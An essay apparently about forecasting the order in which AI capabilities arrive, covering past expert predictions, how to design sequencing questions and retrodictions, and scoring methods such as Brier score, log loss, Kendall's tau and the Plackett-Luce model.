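The Forecasting Research Institute, a non-profit research group, has compared specialists with superforecasters, people who did exceptionally well in earlier forecasting tournaments. In its 2022 tournament on existential risk, the median superforecaster predicted that an AI would win gold at the Mathematical Olympiad in 2035, and the median specialist predicted 2030. In a 2025 review of the results, the institute reported that superforecasters had given a 2.3 percent chance of a gold medal by 2025, and specialists 8.6 percent.

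Christiano's 8 percent was therefore close to other specialists' estimates, and Yudkowsky's 16 percent was well above them. General forecasting skill did not help much here. Superforecasters rely on past rates of change, which is usually wise, but progress in theorem proving before 2022 was a poor guide to progress once developers trained general models on mathematics.

In 2025 the institute also started a standing panel of more than 300 experts on AI. Its median member gave a 60 percent chance that AI would solve, or substantially help to solve, a Millennium Prize Problem by 2040. Alpöge's collaboration with Claude clearly counts under this wording, which avoids the difficulty with "automated proof". It came 14 years before the deadline. The 60 percent figure is not a bad forecast in itself, but it suggests that few of the panel expected the event within a year or so.

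Forecasters can also overreact. Mowshowitz quotes a report that, within a week of the Riemann proof, the probability on a prediction market that P versus NP, another Millennium problem, would be resolved before 2028 rose from 5 percent to more than 50 percent. Mowshowitz thinks 5 percent had been too low but the rise was excessive. Traders had apparently gone from treating such problems as out of reach to treating them as interchangeable. One proof is some evidence about the next, but we can't infer from it how much harder the next one is.

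### Wrong about the order or only about the speed

Forecasts in the 2016 survey were off by different factors for different tasks, so no single correction would fix them all. If they had all been off by the same factor, the predicted order would still have been right. As a rough measure, the ratio of actual to expected waiting time was about 0.9 for poker, 0.6 for simple programs, 0.7 for the essay, 0.3 for the Putnam and 0.2 for research mathematics. For laundry it is at least 1.6.

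However, the ratio could also fall for later milestones if all of AI sped up, not just mathematics. Suppose AI had progressed at the expected rate until about 2022 and then ten times as fast. Milestones due before 2022 would have arrived on time, and those due in the following decades would have arrived within a few years, in the expected order. An unforeseen general acceleration like this could explain much of the researchers' error about the Putnam.

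A general acceleration doesn't explain the results for laundry and wiring. It should have brought laundry no later than 2022 and wiring before the hard mathematics. The respondents got the order wrong in the same direction both times, underestimating how much faster AI would progress at work with symbols than at work with hands. The roboticist Hans Moravec described this pattern in 1988. He observed that it is comparatively easy to make computers reason at an adult level and very hard to give them the perception and movement of a one-year-old. The researchers surveyed in 2016 and 2023 would have known of this pattern, but seem to have allowed too little for it.

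Models learned some mathematics before some tasks that people find easy, but other mathematics came later. GPT-4, for example, could write a good history essay but failed at long multiplication. A forecaster ten years ago who treated mathematics as a single capability would have been wrong about part of it, whether they placed it early or late. Ranking tasks by how hard people find them worked better within a subject than across subjects. In mathematics, models reached Olympiad gold before they matched the best Putnam entrants, and did both before proving the Riemann hypothesis, as mathematicians would have expected.

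## How to collect sequencing forecasts before the outcome is known

Christiano's question about the Riemann hypothesis was one line long, and five years later people can still argue about whether the proof was "automated". For a cleaner record, someone has to settle such points before anyone knows the outcome. Existing question sets rarely cover the order in which capabilities arrive, but an organiser could build a competition largely from methods that forecasters and machine-learning researchers already use.

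### Settling the terms in advance

The organiser writes down, say, 20 milestones, then tests current models and removes any milestone that a model has already passed. The organiser must also write down the removal rule in advance, because choosing which milestones to drop after seeing the scores could influence the outcome. If all 20 remain, they form 190 pairs. The organiser draws some of these pairs at random, and every forecaster answers all the pairs drawn.

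Each milestone needs a task, a threshold and limits on effort: how many attempts a model gets, which tools it may use, how much time and money it may spend, and what help people may give it. These limits can affect whether a milestone counts as reached. In February 2025, *Forecasting Frontier Language Model Agent Capabilities* predicted that in early 2026 agents with only basic support would score 54 percent on SWE-Bench Verified, a test of fixing real software faults, and the best agents would score 87 percent. On that forecast, whether AI had passed 70 percent by early 2026 would depend on which agents counted.

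*AI benchmarking has a Y-axis problem* argues that benchmark scores can show whether a model can do something yet, but are unreliable for judging how large an improvement is. Sequencing forecasts avoid this common difficulty because a question about order only requires knowing whether a model can do each thing yet.

Forecasts also need a date that nobody can alter. Publishing them immediately provides one. *Anthropic is going all in on ability without intelligence* was published in a rougher state than its writer wanted so that it would predate GPT-5. If the forecasts must stay private at first, the organiser can publish a hash, a short string computed from the file. Changing one character of the file changes the hash, so anyone can later check that the forecasts haven't been edited. Zhao, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Reading the Tea Leaves, Again*, fixed most of their test sets this way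 before testing any model.

Finally, the organiser names a judge with no stake in the outcome and sets a closing date. Metaculus already does much of this. Its question *Will GPT-4 exhibit a capability jump for Leetcode questions before 2024?* (2023) opened two days after GPT-4's release, closed on 31 December and resolved as "No" the next day. Its 47 forecasters had put the chance of a jump at 8 percent. On related questions, forecasters predict a date or a score. Two date forecasts don't determine the probability that one capability arrives before the other, so the organiser has to ask for the order directly.

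### Three questions written out

The first sample question asks which of two capabilities will come first.

> Which will a publicly available AI model do first: (A) prepare a small company's annual accounts from scanned receipts and bank statements, with every total within 1 percent of an accountant's figure, for at least 30 of 50 companies, or (B) give the exact number of objects in a photograph of a cluttered shelf, for at least 190 of 200 photographs? Models may run code but not search the internet. They get one attempt per case, two hours, $20 and no human help beyond the written instructions. The organiser uses unpublished cases to test every model that OpenAI, Anthropic or Google offers to paying users, within 14 days of its release. The order depends on when the models were released, not when they were tested. A named statistician with no ties to these companies judges the results.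 The question closes on 31 December 2028. What probability do you give each of these four answers: A first, B first, both in the same release, or neither by the closing date?

Counting is far easier for people, which suggests that B will come first. But developers can train models on accounts whose totals a program can check, which suggests that A will. A pair like this is more informative than one on which every rule of thumb agrees.

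The second question ties capabilities to a loss. It uses base models, which have had no post-training.

> What probability do you give the model described here of passing each of ten tasks? It is the first open-weight base model whose loss is at least 5 percent below the lowest that the organiser has measured on any such model by 31 January 2027. The organiser measures loss in bits per character on a private collection of unpublished text. The tasks are to multiply two six-digit numbers; reverse a 20-letter string; decode a sentence in Morse code; count the words in a paragraph; say what a 30-line program prints; find the wrong line in an algebraic derivation; find a checkmate in three moves; solve a cryptic crossword clue; date an obscure historical event; and pick the author of an unsigned paragraph from ten novelists. Each task has 200 new questions, and the model passes if it answers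 at least 100 exactly. It is given five solved examples and must answer at once, without tools or written steps. A named outside researcher repeats the tests and judges the results. The question closes when a model qualifies, and is void if none does by 31 December 2028.

If the model passes four of ten tasks, we learn the order of 24 of the 45 pairs, since each passed task came before each failed one. If it passes all ten, we learn nothing about their order. The organiser should therefore choose tasks so that the model seems likely to pass about half. The organiser should also collect forecasts early, because the milestone could arrive suddenly. overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026) reports that OpenAI considers another avalanche of pretraining advances conceivable as soon as 2027.

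The third question compares a future model with its predecessor, here OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra.

> What is the probability that GPT-7 will pass each of six tasks? GPT-7 means the first model that OpenAI offers to paying users under a name beginning with "GPT-7". The tasks are to transcribe a page of handwritten sheet music without error; rebuild a small program from a video of someone using it; find the one altered figure in a 300-page annual report; beat a club player at a board game invented for the test; run a simulated shop at a profit for a year; and write a short story that two of three editors prefer to a published one. Each task has 100 unpublished cases, and the organiser keeps a task only if GPT-6.2 Astra scores below 20 percent on it in February 2027. After GPT-7 is released, both models take a new set of cases in the same week. GPT-7 passes a task if it scores at least 60 percent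 with the same tools, one attempt per case and a limit of $50 per case. A task is void if GPT-6.2 Astra scores 20 percent or more on the new cases. If OpenAI has withdrawn GPT-6.2 Astra, its February scores stand. A named outside evaluator judges the results. The whole question is void if GPT-7 has not appeared by 31 December 2028.

The gap between 20 and 60 percent makes it less likely that luck will be mistaken for a gain in capability. With a single threshold of 50 percent, two models that both have a true success rate of 50 percent would appear to go from failing to passing about a quarter of the time.

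### Hiding results that already exist

Questions about future models can take years to resolve, but a retrodiction takes weeks. In the 2022 exchange about sudden jumps, Christiano suggested asking someone to predict large models' results on a task from smaller models, without seeing the large models' results. The forecaster would see how the task defines success, the small models' perplexity on the answers, how much their outputs vary, and how all this differs between questions. He acknowledged that he and Branwen would need numbers before they could bet on the result.

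An organiser could test forecasts of order by writing 40 new tasks and running them on every size of an open model family such as Pythia. Forecasters would get full results for models with up to 1 billion parameters, then predict which tasks the larger models pass first. The tasks should be new because forecasters could look up how these models did on old ones.

Hiding every result above a certain model size makes the test harder and much closer to real forecasting than hiding a random selection. *How Predictable Are Large Language Model Capabilities?* (2023) predicted BIG-bench results from model size and other details, and accounted for more than 95 percent of the variation when the hidden results were chosen at random. Random selection makes the task easier because a forecaster may know how slightly smaller and slightly larger models did on the same task.

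The size limit can be too high or too low. Ruan and colleagues normally fitted their curves to models trained with no more compute than the 7-billion-parameter LLaMA 2. On two arithmetic tasks, so many of those models were close to perfect that prediction was trivial, and the researchers cut the limit to a quarter of its usual value. If the limit is too low, every visible model scores at chance, which is when Snell and colleagues found prediction hardest. An organiser could find a limit at which the visible models beat chance on about half of a set of practice tasks, then use that limit for the real tasks.

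For a second exercise, the organiser could shuffle the small models' loss curves, remove the labels and ask forecasters to match each curve to its task, which Branwen doubts anyone could do. In a similar test, Zhao and colleagues gave language models two training curves and two anonymised settings, and asked which setting had produced which curve. The five strongest of nine models were right more than 80 percent of the time, but three did no better than chance.

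The main test by Zhao and colleagues covers 682 training runs. The forecaster gets the first fifth of a run, along with its settings and code, and predicts the rest. Two of the test's safeguards would also suit a test of forecasts about the order in which capabilities appear. It keeps runs that share part of their history in the same set, so a forecaster can't train on one and be tested on the other. It also compares every forecast with the simple guess that the last visible value will not change.

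*A GPT-4 Capability Forecasting Challenge* (Carlini, 2023) is a much simpler retrodiction that has been online since August 2023. Players see a question, such as what the capital of France is, and estimate the probability that GPT-4 answered it correctly at launch. Their estimates show which questions they think are harder for GPT-4, but not when models learned to answer them.

### Betting on a basket of trends

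In the 2021 debates, Cotra proposed a bet that would not depend on a single event. The bet would be on whether, out of N measures of performance, more than K would break upward from their trend with model size within two or three years. Yudkowsky, who expected more surprises, would bet yes, and Christiano would bet no. Cotra was also willing to count downward breaks instead.

Suppose the basket has 20 measures, and a break is a score so high that it would occur only 2.5 percent of the time if the trend held. If errors were independent, more than three breaks would occur by chance about 0.1 percent of the time. However, measures tend to break together. Epoch AI notes that two speedups roughly coincided with the rise of reasoning models: one in its capability index in April 2024, and one of 40 percent that October in a separate measure of how long a task AI can complete. Both trends are over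 time rather than model size, so they don't settle Cotra's bet, but they show how one new training method could be counted as several breaks.

Yudkowsky was nervous about how Christiano would define a "break", but he thought the deeper problem was finding anything to bet on. Each of them thought his own view fitted the present world well, so each would answer a near-term question by extending the same graph. Yudkowsky imagined pointing to a trend in which AI took less and less time to get from human level to far beyond it, and Christiano betting on that trend too, even though Yudkowsky saw it as support for his own view.

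Asking about two tasks with similar expected onsets doesn't solve this, because both men could use the same graphs to arrive at the same 55 percent forecast. Hiding the graphs might solve it. Yudkowsky thought betting would be easier if neither of them could see a measure's history apart from, for example, its values in 2010 and 2011, though they would also have to know little about the field. Retrodiction on new tasks comes close to this.

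An organiser could also ask each forecaster for two probabilities, one based only on their theory and one based on everything they know. Yudkowsky suspected that Christiano's view, without the data, would have predicted fewer broken trends than had occurred. Recording the first probability would let people test such suspicions.

Small disagreements can also add up. Christiano calculated that if he gave each of eight events a 4 percent chance and Yudkowsky gave each 12 percent, the record would favour Christiano by a factor of two if none happened. If one happened, it would favour Yudkowsky by a factor of about 1.5. A useful competition therefore needs dozens of questions about unlikely events.

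The objection is serious for a bet, which requires two people who disagree. It matters less for a public record, because two forecasters who agree can both be wrong. The basket has a different weakness for predicting order, because it counts how many measures break without recording which ones. *Forecasting Frontier Language Model Agent Capabilities* cites earlier work that could predict overall performance on BIG-bench but not performance on individual tasks, so it is probably easier to forecast how many measures will break than which ones. The organiser could fix this by asking each side which five measures will break first.

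### Threats to a fair record

Developers seldom publish their models' loss, as Kaplan says. Pachocki explains that OpenAI hesitated to publish its own because the figures show competitors more clearly where it stands. Published figures can also be hard to interpret. According to Mowshowitz, OpenAI admits that its test text is small, and the philosopher Toby Ord worries that the shape of OpenAI's loss curve is an artefact of measurement. The second sample question therefore uses open-weight models, whose loss anyone can measure. A company that wants to keep its loss secret at first could publish a hash of the figure when pretraining ends and reveal the figure later.

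Companies may keep strong models unreleased. OpenAI's loss figures include an internal model, which Cotra and Denain left out of their fitted trend. If an internal model gains one capability in March and another in June, and the company releases it in September, the public sees both at once. The correct answer is then "both in the same release", but that answer omits the order. Evaluators working inside the company could record the order, an idea Kaplan has raised. Companies may also stop work for a time. The Rupture Brief reports that OpenAI paused the training and evaluation of its top models in September 2026, which is a reason to state in advance how a forecast will be handled if a named model never appears.

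A model may have a capability well before anyone announces it. According to an autumn 2026 entry in *anaguma's Shortform*, the mathematician Tristan Buckmaster said OpenAI researchers had told him that an internal model had produced a proof that would resolve the Navier–Stokes problem. Insiders can therefore know an outcome while outsiders are still forecasting it, so the organiser should ask forecasters to disclose such knowledge. A capability can also go unnoticed because nobody has tested for it. To limit this, the organiser should run every task on every eligible model and retest older models whenever a new one passes.

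Test questions can leak into training data, which makes a capability seem to arrive early. Keeping the questions private only partly solves this, because testing a closed model usually means sending them to its developer. The organiser therefore needs new questions for each round. Developers may also train for a milestone once they know about it. Yudkowsky expected trends on public benchmarks to continue partly for this reason.

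Forecasters who can choose their questions will pick easy pairs, such as whether models will multiply three-digit numbers before six-digit ones. A compulsory random draw prevents that, but many random pairs are easy too. In *Can LLMs predict the outcomes of machine learning experiments?*, Bansal, Pareja and colleagues (2026) tested whether language models could predict how a proposed change would affect an experiment's score. To get a mix of outcomes, they asked for half of the 288 proposals to make the score worse. An organiser can't balance outcomes that haven't happened, but can add pairs for which simple rules predict different orders.

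### Simple rules to beat

A forecaster who gets three-quarters of the pairs right may do no better than a simple rule. The organiser should therefore write down several such rules at the start and enter each rule's predictions alongside the forecasters'.

The most obvious rule is that models will first learn what people find easier. The organiser can measure difficulty by the share of people who succeed or the time they take. But *Anthropic is going all in on ability without intelligence* points out that in a well-known set of timed tasks, the longer ones also require far more specialist knowledge. Recording time and specialist knowledge separately would show which of them predicts the order.

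A second rule is that models learn the parts of a task before the whole. It held in most of the comparisons Liu and colleagues made, but it doesn't rank the many pairs of tasks where neither contains the other.

The organiser can also predict the order from how often each skill appears in training text, by counting examples in a large public collection. This works at least for skills that have a fixed wording.

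It is also worth entering the guess that the task with the higher score today will pass first. The method behind Epoch's index gives a more refined version of this guess, and according to hugobowne's *Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)*, it works even when some models haven't taken every test. Such rules fail when something is about to change. Zhao and colleagues compared 36 pairs of training runs that differed in a piece of code, which took effect only after the visible part of the run. Picking the current leader was right 46 percent of the time, while two strong language models that read a description of the code got all 36 pairs right.

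A crowd's pooled forecast is usually harder to beat than any one forecaster's. In *Large Language Model Prediction Capabilities*, Schoenegger and Park (2023) entered GPT-4 in a three-month Metaculus tournament with 843 participants and found its forecasts significantly less accurate than the median human forecast. The comparison is fair only if contestants answer before they see the crowd's forecast. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* (2025) warns that a language model that finds the market's probability can copy it and appear as accurate as the crowd.

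The baselines should also include current language models, since some already predict experiments moderately well. Claude Opus 5.5, the best model tested by Bansal and colleagues, was right 82 percent of the time about whether a change would raise or lower the score. People may not find such predictions easy. In a small trial in *Anticipatory Evaluation of Language Models* (2025), seven doctoral students predicted models' test scores from written descriptions of the tests and were off by 19.6 points on average. Always guessing the mean score would have been off by 21.7. In a retrodiction, the organiser has to check when a language model's training data ends, because a model trained after the results came out may reproduce them from its training data.

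## How to score a forecast of order

Forecasters usually answer a question about order with a probability. Christiano, for example, gave a one-in-three chance that a proof of the Riemann hypothesis would come before rapid economic growth. A scoring rule is a formula that turns such a probability and the outcome into a number. Statisticians can also score a whole ranking, but the pairs within a ranking depend on each other, so the 45 pairs in a ranking of ten items provide much less evidence than 45 separate questions would.

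### Scoring one pair

The Brier score is the squared difference between the forecast probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. The logarithmic score, or log loss, is −ln q, where q is the probability the forecaster gave to what happened. Lower is better on both scores. Log loss is also used to measure a language model's error on one token.

| Probability given to what happened | Brier score | Log loss |
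|---|---|---|
| 90% | 0.01 | 0.11 |
| 50% (a coin flip) | 0.25 | 0.69 |
| 33% (Christiano) | 0.44 | 1.10 |
| 1% | 0.98 | 4.61 |

Both rules are proper, which means that forecasters get the best expected score by reporting the probability they believe. Aldous (2019), in *A Prediction Tournament Paradox*, gives the short proof for the Brier score. If the true probability is p and the forecaster reports q, the expected score is

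p(1 − q)² + (1 − p)q² = p(1 − p) + (q − p)²

The term p(1 − p) comes from chance, and no forecaster can avoid it. The term (q − p)² comes from the forecaster's own error, and it is zero only when q equals p. Without the squares, the rule would not be proper, because someone who believed the chance was one in three would get the best expected score by reporting zero. According to *Proper scoring rules for estimation and forecast evaluation* (2025), meteorologists first used proper rules to rate their forecasts, and economists use them to get people to reveal what they believe.

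The Brier score and log loss can disagree when a question has more than two answers. MacKay (2025), in *Who has the best probabilities?*, imagines a football match that Brazil wins. One forecaster gave 55 percent to a win and 45 percent to a draw. A second gave 50 percent to a win, 30 percent to a draw and 20 percent to a loss. The second forecaster gets the better Brier score, because that score also penalises putting a lot of probability on a single wrong answer. The first does better on log loss, which depends only on the probability given to the actual result. Log loss is therefore the more natural choice for a question with answers such as "A first", "B first", "both in the same release" and "neither". However, a forecaster who gives zero probability to something that then happens gets an infinite penalty, so an organiser might not accept any probability below 1 percent.

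One result is weak evidence of a forecaster's skill. Suppose one in three was exactly the right probability for the Riemann question. Christiano's forecast would then have had a one in three chance of getting the bad score it did, 0.44, and would otherwise have scored 0.11. Its average would be 0.22, which is better than the coin flip's 0.25. The outcome favours the coin flip over his forecast by only 1.5 to 1, the ratio of the probabilities they gave to that outcome.

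### Scoring a ranking

Suppose a forecaster predicts that five milestones will arrive in the order A, B, C, D, E. By the closing date, four have arrived in the order B, A, D, C, and E is still to come. The five milestones form ten pairs, and the forecaster put two of them in the wrong order, A–B and C–D.

Kendall's tau, which Maurice Kendall introduced in 1938, is the number of pairs in the right order minus the number in the wrong order, divided by the total number of pairs. Here it is (8 − 2)/10, or 0.6. A perfect forecast scores 1, a reversed one scores −1, and random guessing averages 0.

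A forecast of only five milestones can get a high tau by chance. A tau of 0.6 means that two of the ten pairs are reversed. Of the 120 possible orders, one has no reversed pairs, four have one and nine have two, so a random order would do at least this well 14 times in 120, or about 12 percent of the time.

More milestones make the same score more convincing. With ten milestones there are 45 pairs, and if the forecaster again reverses a fifth of them, tau is still 0.6. Valz and McLeod, in *A tremendously simplified derivation of the variance of Kendall's τ*, show how much tau varies by chance. They go through an order from start to finish and count, for each item, how many of the items ahead of it should have come after it. In a random order, this count for the fourth item is equally likely to be 0, 1, 2 or 3, and the same holds for every other position. Adding up the counts gives the number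 of reversed pairs, and from this they derive the variance of tau for n items:

2(2n + 5) / (9n(n − 1))

Across random orders of ten milestones, tau has a mean of zero and a standard deviation of about 0.25, so a tau of 0.6 is 2.4 standard deviations above the mean. The Encyclopedia of Mathematics article *Kendall coefficient of rank correlation* recommends exact tables for up to ten items and the normal distribution for more. By an exact count, about one in 120 random orders of ten milestones scores 0.6 or better.

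The AI researchers surveyed in 2016 put 11 of 15 pairs of milestones in the right order, which gives a tau of 0.47. A random order of the six milestones would do at least as well 14 percent of the time, so the result is weak evidence that the researchers could predict the order at all.

Tau also doesn't account for confidence or for the time between milestones. A forecaster who was 51 percent sure of every pair gets the same score as one who predicted the same order and was 99 percent sure. Reversing two milestones that arrive a week apart lowers the score as much as reversing two that arrive ten years apart.

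### Milestones that have not happened yet

In the five-milestone example, E had not arrived, but the forecaster still got credit for placing it last. Whenever E arrives, it will come after A, B, C and D, so its order relative to each of them is already known. Statisticians call an event censored if it had not happened when observation ended.

The order of two censored milestones is unknown. Suppose the forecaster had also listed a sixth milestone, F, after E, and neither E nor F has arrived. Of the 15 pairs, 12 are right, 2 are wrong, and the pair of E and F is unknown. Leaving that pair out gives a score of (12 − 2)/14, or 0.71. Statisticians call this version Goodman and Kruskal's gamma.

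Medical researchers face the same problem when they predict which patients will die first and some patients outlive the study. *Effective Ways to Build and Evaluate Individual Survival Distributions* (2018) gives an example with five patients in which only 6 of the 10 possible pairs can be compared. Some of the other pairs are lost because doctors stop following patients at different times. If one patient left the study in March and another died in June, nobody knows who died first. The same could happen with AI milestones if an organiser ran out of unpublished questions for one task and stopped testing models on it early. Using the same closing date for every milestone avoids this.

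Censoring also increases the effect of luck on the score. If five of ten milestones have not yet been reached, only 35 of the 45 pairs can be scored. The five unreached milestones can be treated as tied for last place, and Valz and McLeod extended their formula to cover ties. The standard deviation of the score then rises from 0.25 to 0.30.

The lost pairs all involve milestones that come late, so they are not a random sample. In a study of patients with repeated cancers, *Bayesian estimation of a semiparametric recurrent event model* (Shin, Li and colleagues, 2018) corrected for a similar bias by giving more weight to the kinds of pair that were less likely to be observed. That correction can't help when every milestone has the same closing date, because two milestones that both arrive after that date have no chance of being observed in order. A good score is therefore evidence that a forecaster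 judges the early milestones well, but it doesn't show that the forecaster is equally good at the late ones.

### Probabilities for whole orders

A forecaster who wants credit for confidence has to give a probability to every possible order. Ten milestones have more than 3.6 million orders, too many to fill in by hand. The Plackett-Luce model calculates all of these probabilities from one number per milestone. *Modelling rankings in R* (2018) traces the model to R. Duncan Luce's 1959 choice axiom and a 1975 paper by Robin Plackett.

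The forecaster gives each milestone a positive weight, with larger weights for milestones expected sooner. The chance that a milestone comes first is its weight divided by the sum of all the weights. Once that milestone is removed, the chance that another comes second is its weight divided by the sum of the remaining weights, and so on down the order.

Suppose A, B and C have weights 4, 2 and 1. A comes first with probability 4/7. B then beats C with probability 2/3, so the order A, B, C has probability 4/7 × 2/3, or 8/21. The order B, A, C has probability 2/7 × 4/5, or 8/35. The table compares all six orders with a uniform guess, which gives each a probability of 1/6 and always has a log loss of 1.79.

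| Actual order | Probability | Log loss | Kendall's tau |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, B, C | 8/21 (38.1%) | 0.97 | 1 |
| B, A, C | 8/35 (22.9%) | 1.48 | 0.33 |
| A, C, B | 4/21 (19.0%) | 1.66 | 0.33 |
| C, A, B | 2/21 (9.5%) | 2.35 | −0.33 |
| B, C, A | 2/35 (5.7%) | 2.86 | −0.33 |
| C, B, A | 1/21 (4.8%) | 3.04 | −1 |

The forecaster beats the uniform guess if any of the three most likely orders occurs, though only narrowly for the third. Tau gives B, A, C and A, C, B the same score, but the forecaster considered B, A, C more likely and receives a smaller penalty if it occurs.

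The model also handles censored milestones easily. If A has arrived and B and C haven't, the score uses only the 4/7 chance of A coming first. An organiser can also drop a milestone that turns out to be badly worded. *Online Preselection with Context Information under the Plackett-Luce Model* (2020) gives the formula for any subset of the items, which uses the same weights. The chance that A comes before B is 4/(4 + 2), or two-thirds, whether or not C is on the list.

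Ties are harder to handle, and two milestones will often arrive in the same release. The software described in *Modelling rankings in R* extends the model to allow ties. *Pareto-Optimal Anytime Algorithms via Bayesian Racing* (2026) points out a drawback of this extension, which is that the chance of one item beating another can then depend on which other items are on the list.

### Why 45 pairs are not 45 tests

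If A comes before B and B comes before C, then A must come before C, so the third pair adds no new information. Ten milestones give 45 pairs. If those pairs were independent, random guessing would get 36 or more right about once in 30,000 attempts, but a random order of the milestones does so about once in 120. Tau varies about as much with ten milestones as it would with 16 independent pairs.

That figure accounts only for logic. Capabilities can also share a cause, and the Plackett-Luce model assumes that they don't. *Recent advances in the Bradley--Terry Model* (2026) mentions that the model can be interpreted using exponential distributions, which describe the wait for an event that is equally likely to happen at any moment. With weights of 4, 2 and 1 per decade, the average waits for A, B and C are 2.5, 5 and 10 years. The model's probabilities follow if the waits are independent.

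For example, suppose a forecaster thinks there is an even chance that training on checkable answers will work well. If it does, models will reach a programming milestone and a mathematics milestone before robots can fold laundry. If it doesn't, laundry will come before both. The forecaster gives each pair even odds, so the Plackett-Luce model would need three equal weights. Laundry would then have a one-in-three chance of coming second, which the forecaster considers impossible.

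The model goes wrong because it does not account for early results. If the programming milestone arrives first, a forecaster can conclude that the training works and that the mathematics milestone will arrive before the laundry one, but the model keeps the odds between those two at 50:50 whatever came first.

Shared causes also make a forecasting record look larger than it is. If five of ten milestones are symbolic tasks and five are manual, 25 of the 45 pairs compare one kind with the other. A forecaster who expects all the manual tasks to come first will get all 25 wrong through a single mistake if the symbolic tasks all come first instead. Even if the other 20 pairs are right, tau is −0.11. In a smaller example, all four reversed pairs in the 2016 survey involved laundry.

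Some models allow for shared causes. *Active Ranking with Subset-wise Preferences* (2018) describes one, as an alternative to Plackett-Luce, in which the items' random scores follow a joint normal distribution and can be correlated. But with ten milestones, a forecaster might have to specify 45 correlations. It would probably be easier to ask for two or three scenarios, each with a probability and its own set of weights, and average the results. In the laundry example, two scenarios would be enough to make it very unlikely that laundry comes second.

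Researchers who rank algorithms can run them on many separate problems and get a new ranking each time, but there is only one order in which capabilities have appeared at the frontier of AI. Retrodiction, or predicting results that already exist, helps because each family of models adds another ranking, although families that learn tasks in similar orders are not fully independent.

### Separating order from speed

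A shared cause that speeds up every capability equally does not make a forecast of order less accurate. Multiplying all the weights in a Plackett-Luce model by the same number leaves every probability unchanged (*Statistical Inference for Incomplete Ranking Data*, 2017). For example, doubling weights of 4, 2 and 1 per decade to 8, 4 and 2 halves the average waits but does not change the probability of any order. A score based on those probabilities therefore measures only skill at predicting order, as tau does.

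Questions with a closing date mix the two skills, because a forecaster who expects slow progress will put a lot of probability on "neither". Log loss makes it possible to separate them. Suppose a forecaster gives 30 percent to "A first", 10 percent to "B first", 5 percent to "both in the same release" and 55 percent to "neither", and A comes first. The log loss is −ln(0.30), or 1.20, and it splits into two parts:

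- **Speed:** the forecaster gave a 45 percent chance that at least one of the milestones would arrive in time, which costs −ln(0.45), or 0.80.
- **Order:** given that at least one arrived, the forecaster's chance that A would be first was 0.30/0.45, or 67 percent, which costs 0.41.

This forecaster was too pessimistic about speed but did better than a coin flip on order. The parts of the score add up exactly to the total because, as MacKay explains, the log score is the only one that is consistent with conditional probability. The Brier score doesn't split this way.

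If forecasters give dates, an organiser can measure how well they predicted the pace of progress by dividing each actual waiting time by the expected one. For the five milestones in the 2016 survey that AI has reached, the geometric mean of these ratios is about 0.47. The researchers predicted the order of the five correctly but expected them to take, on average, about twice as long as they did.

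### How many milestones it takes

It is much easier to show that a forecaster beats random guessing than to show that one good forecaster beats another. With 20 milestones, Kendall's tau has a standard deviation of 0.16 under random guessing, so a forecaster who orders about two-thirds of the pairs correctly is already two standard deviations above chance.

MacKay compares two forecasters by the difference between their average Brier scores. If their probabilities typically differ by d, then over N independent questions this difference has a standard deviation of at most d/√N. If one forecaster knows the true probabilities and the other is typically off by d, the expected difference is d², so it takes 4/d² questions for it to reach two standard deviations.

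| Typical error of the worse forecaster | Unrelated pairs needed | Milestones needed in one ranking |
|---|---|---|
| 10 percentage points | 400 | about 180 |
| 20 percentage points | 100 | about 48 |
| 30 percentage points | 44 | about 23 |

The last column is a rough guide. It treats a ranking as equivalent to the number of unrelated pairs whose tau would vary as much by chance, and it ignores shared causes, which would raise the numbers further. By this measure, the 190 pairs from 20 milestones are equivalent to about 38 unrelated ones. A competition of that size could identify a forecaster who is typically off by more than 30 points, but it couldn't reliably separate two who differ by 10. A retrodiction with 40 tasks gives the equivalent of about 83 unrelated pairs for each ranking, so running it on several model families is probably the cheapest way to get a useful comparison.

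Real forecasters all make errors, so they are harder to tell apart. In simulations with 100 questions, Aldous found that a forecaster with a typical error of 10 percentage points beat one with an error of 15 points only 78 percent of the time.

Picking the best forecaster from a large field is harder still. Aldous simulated a tournament with 300 contestants whose typical errors ranged from zero to 30 points. The winner was most likely to be around the 100th most accurate, and the very best forecasters never won. Their answers were nearly identical, so their scores were too, while a few of the many less accurate contestants happened to err toward the actual outcomes. The effect weakened when even the best contestants made sizeable errors, as they surely do in AI. Aldous also assumed that contestants err independently, but people who read the same evidence tend to make the same mistakes.

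A prize for the winner alone would give contestants a reason to submit forecasts they don't believe. MacKay describes football forecasting tournaments at the University of York in which contestants who were behind had a reason to gamble on extreme forecasts near the end. MacKay was leading the first tournament and switched to more cautious forecasts to protect the lead. An organiser can encourage honest forecasts by collecting them all at the start and paying every contestant in proportion to their score.
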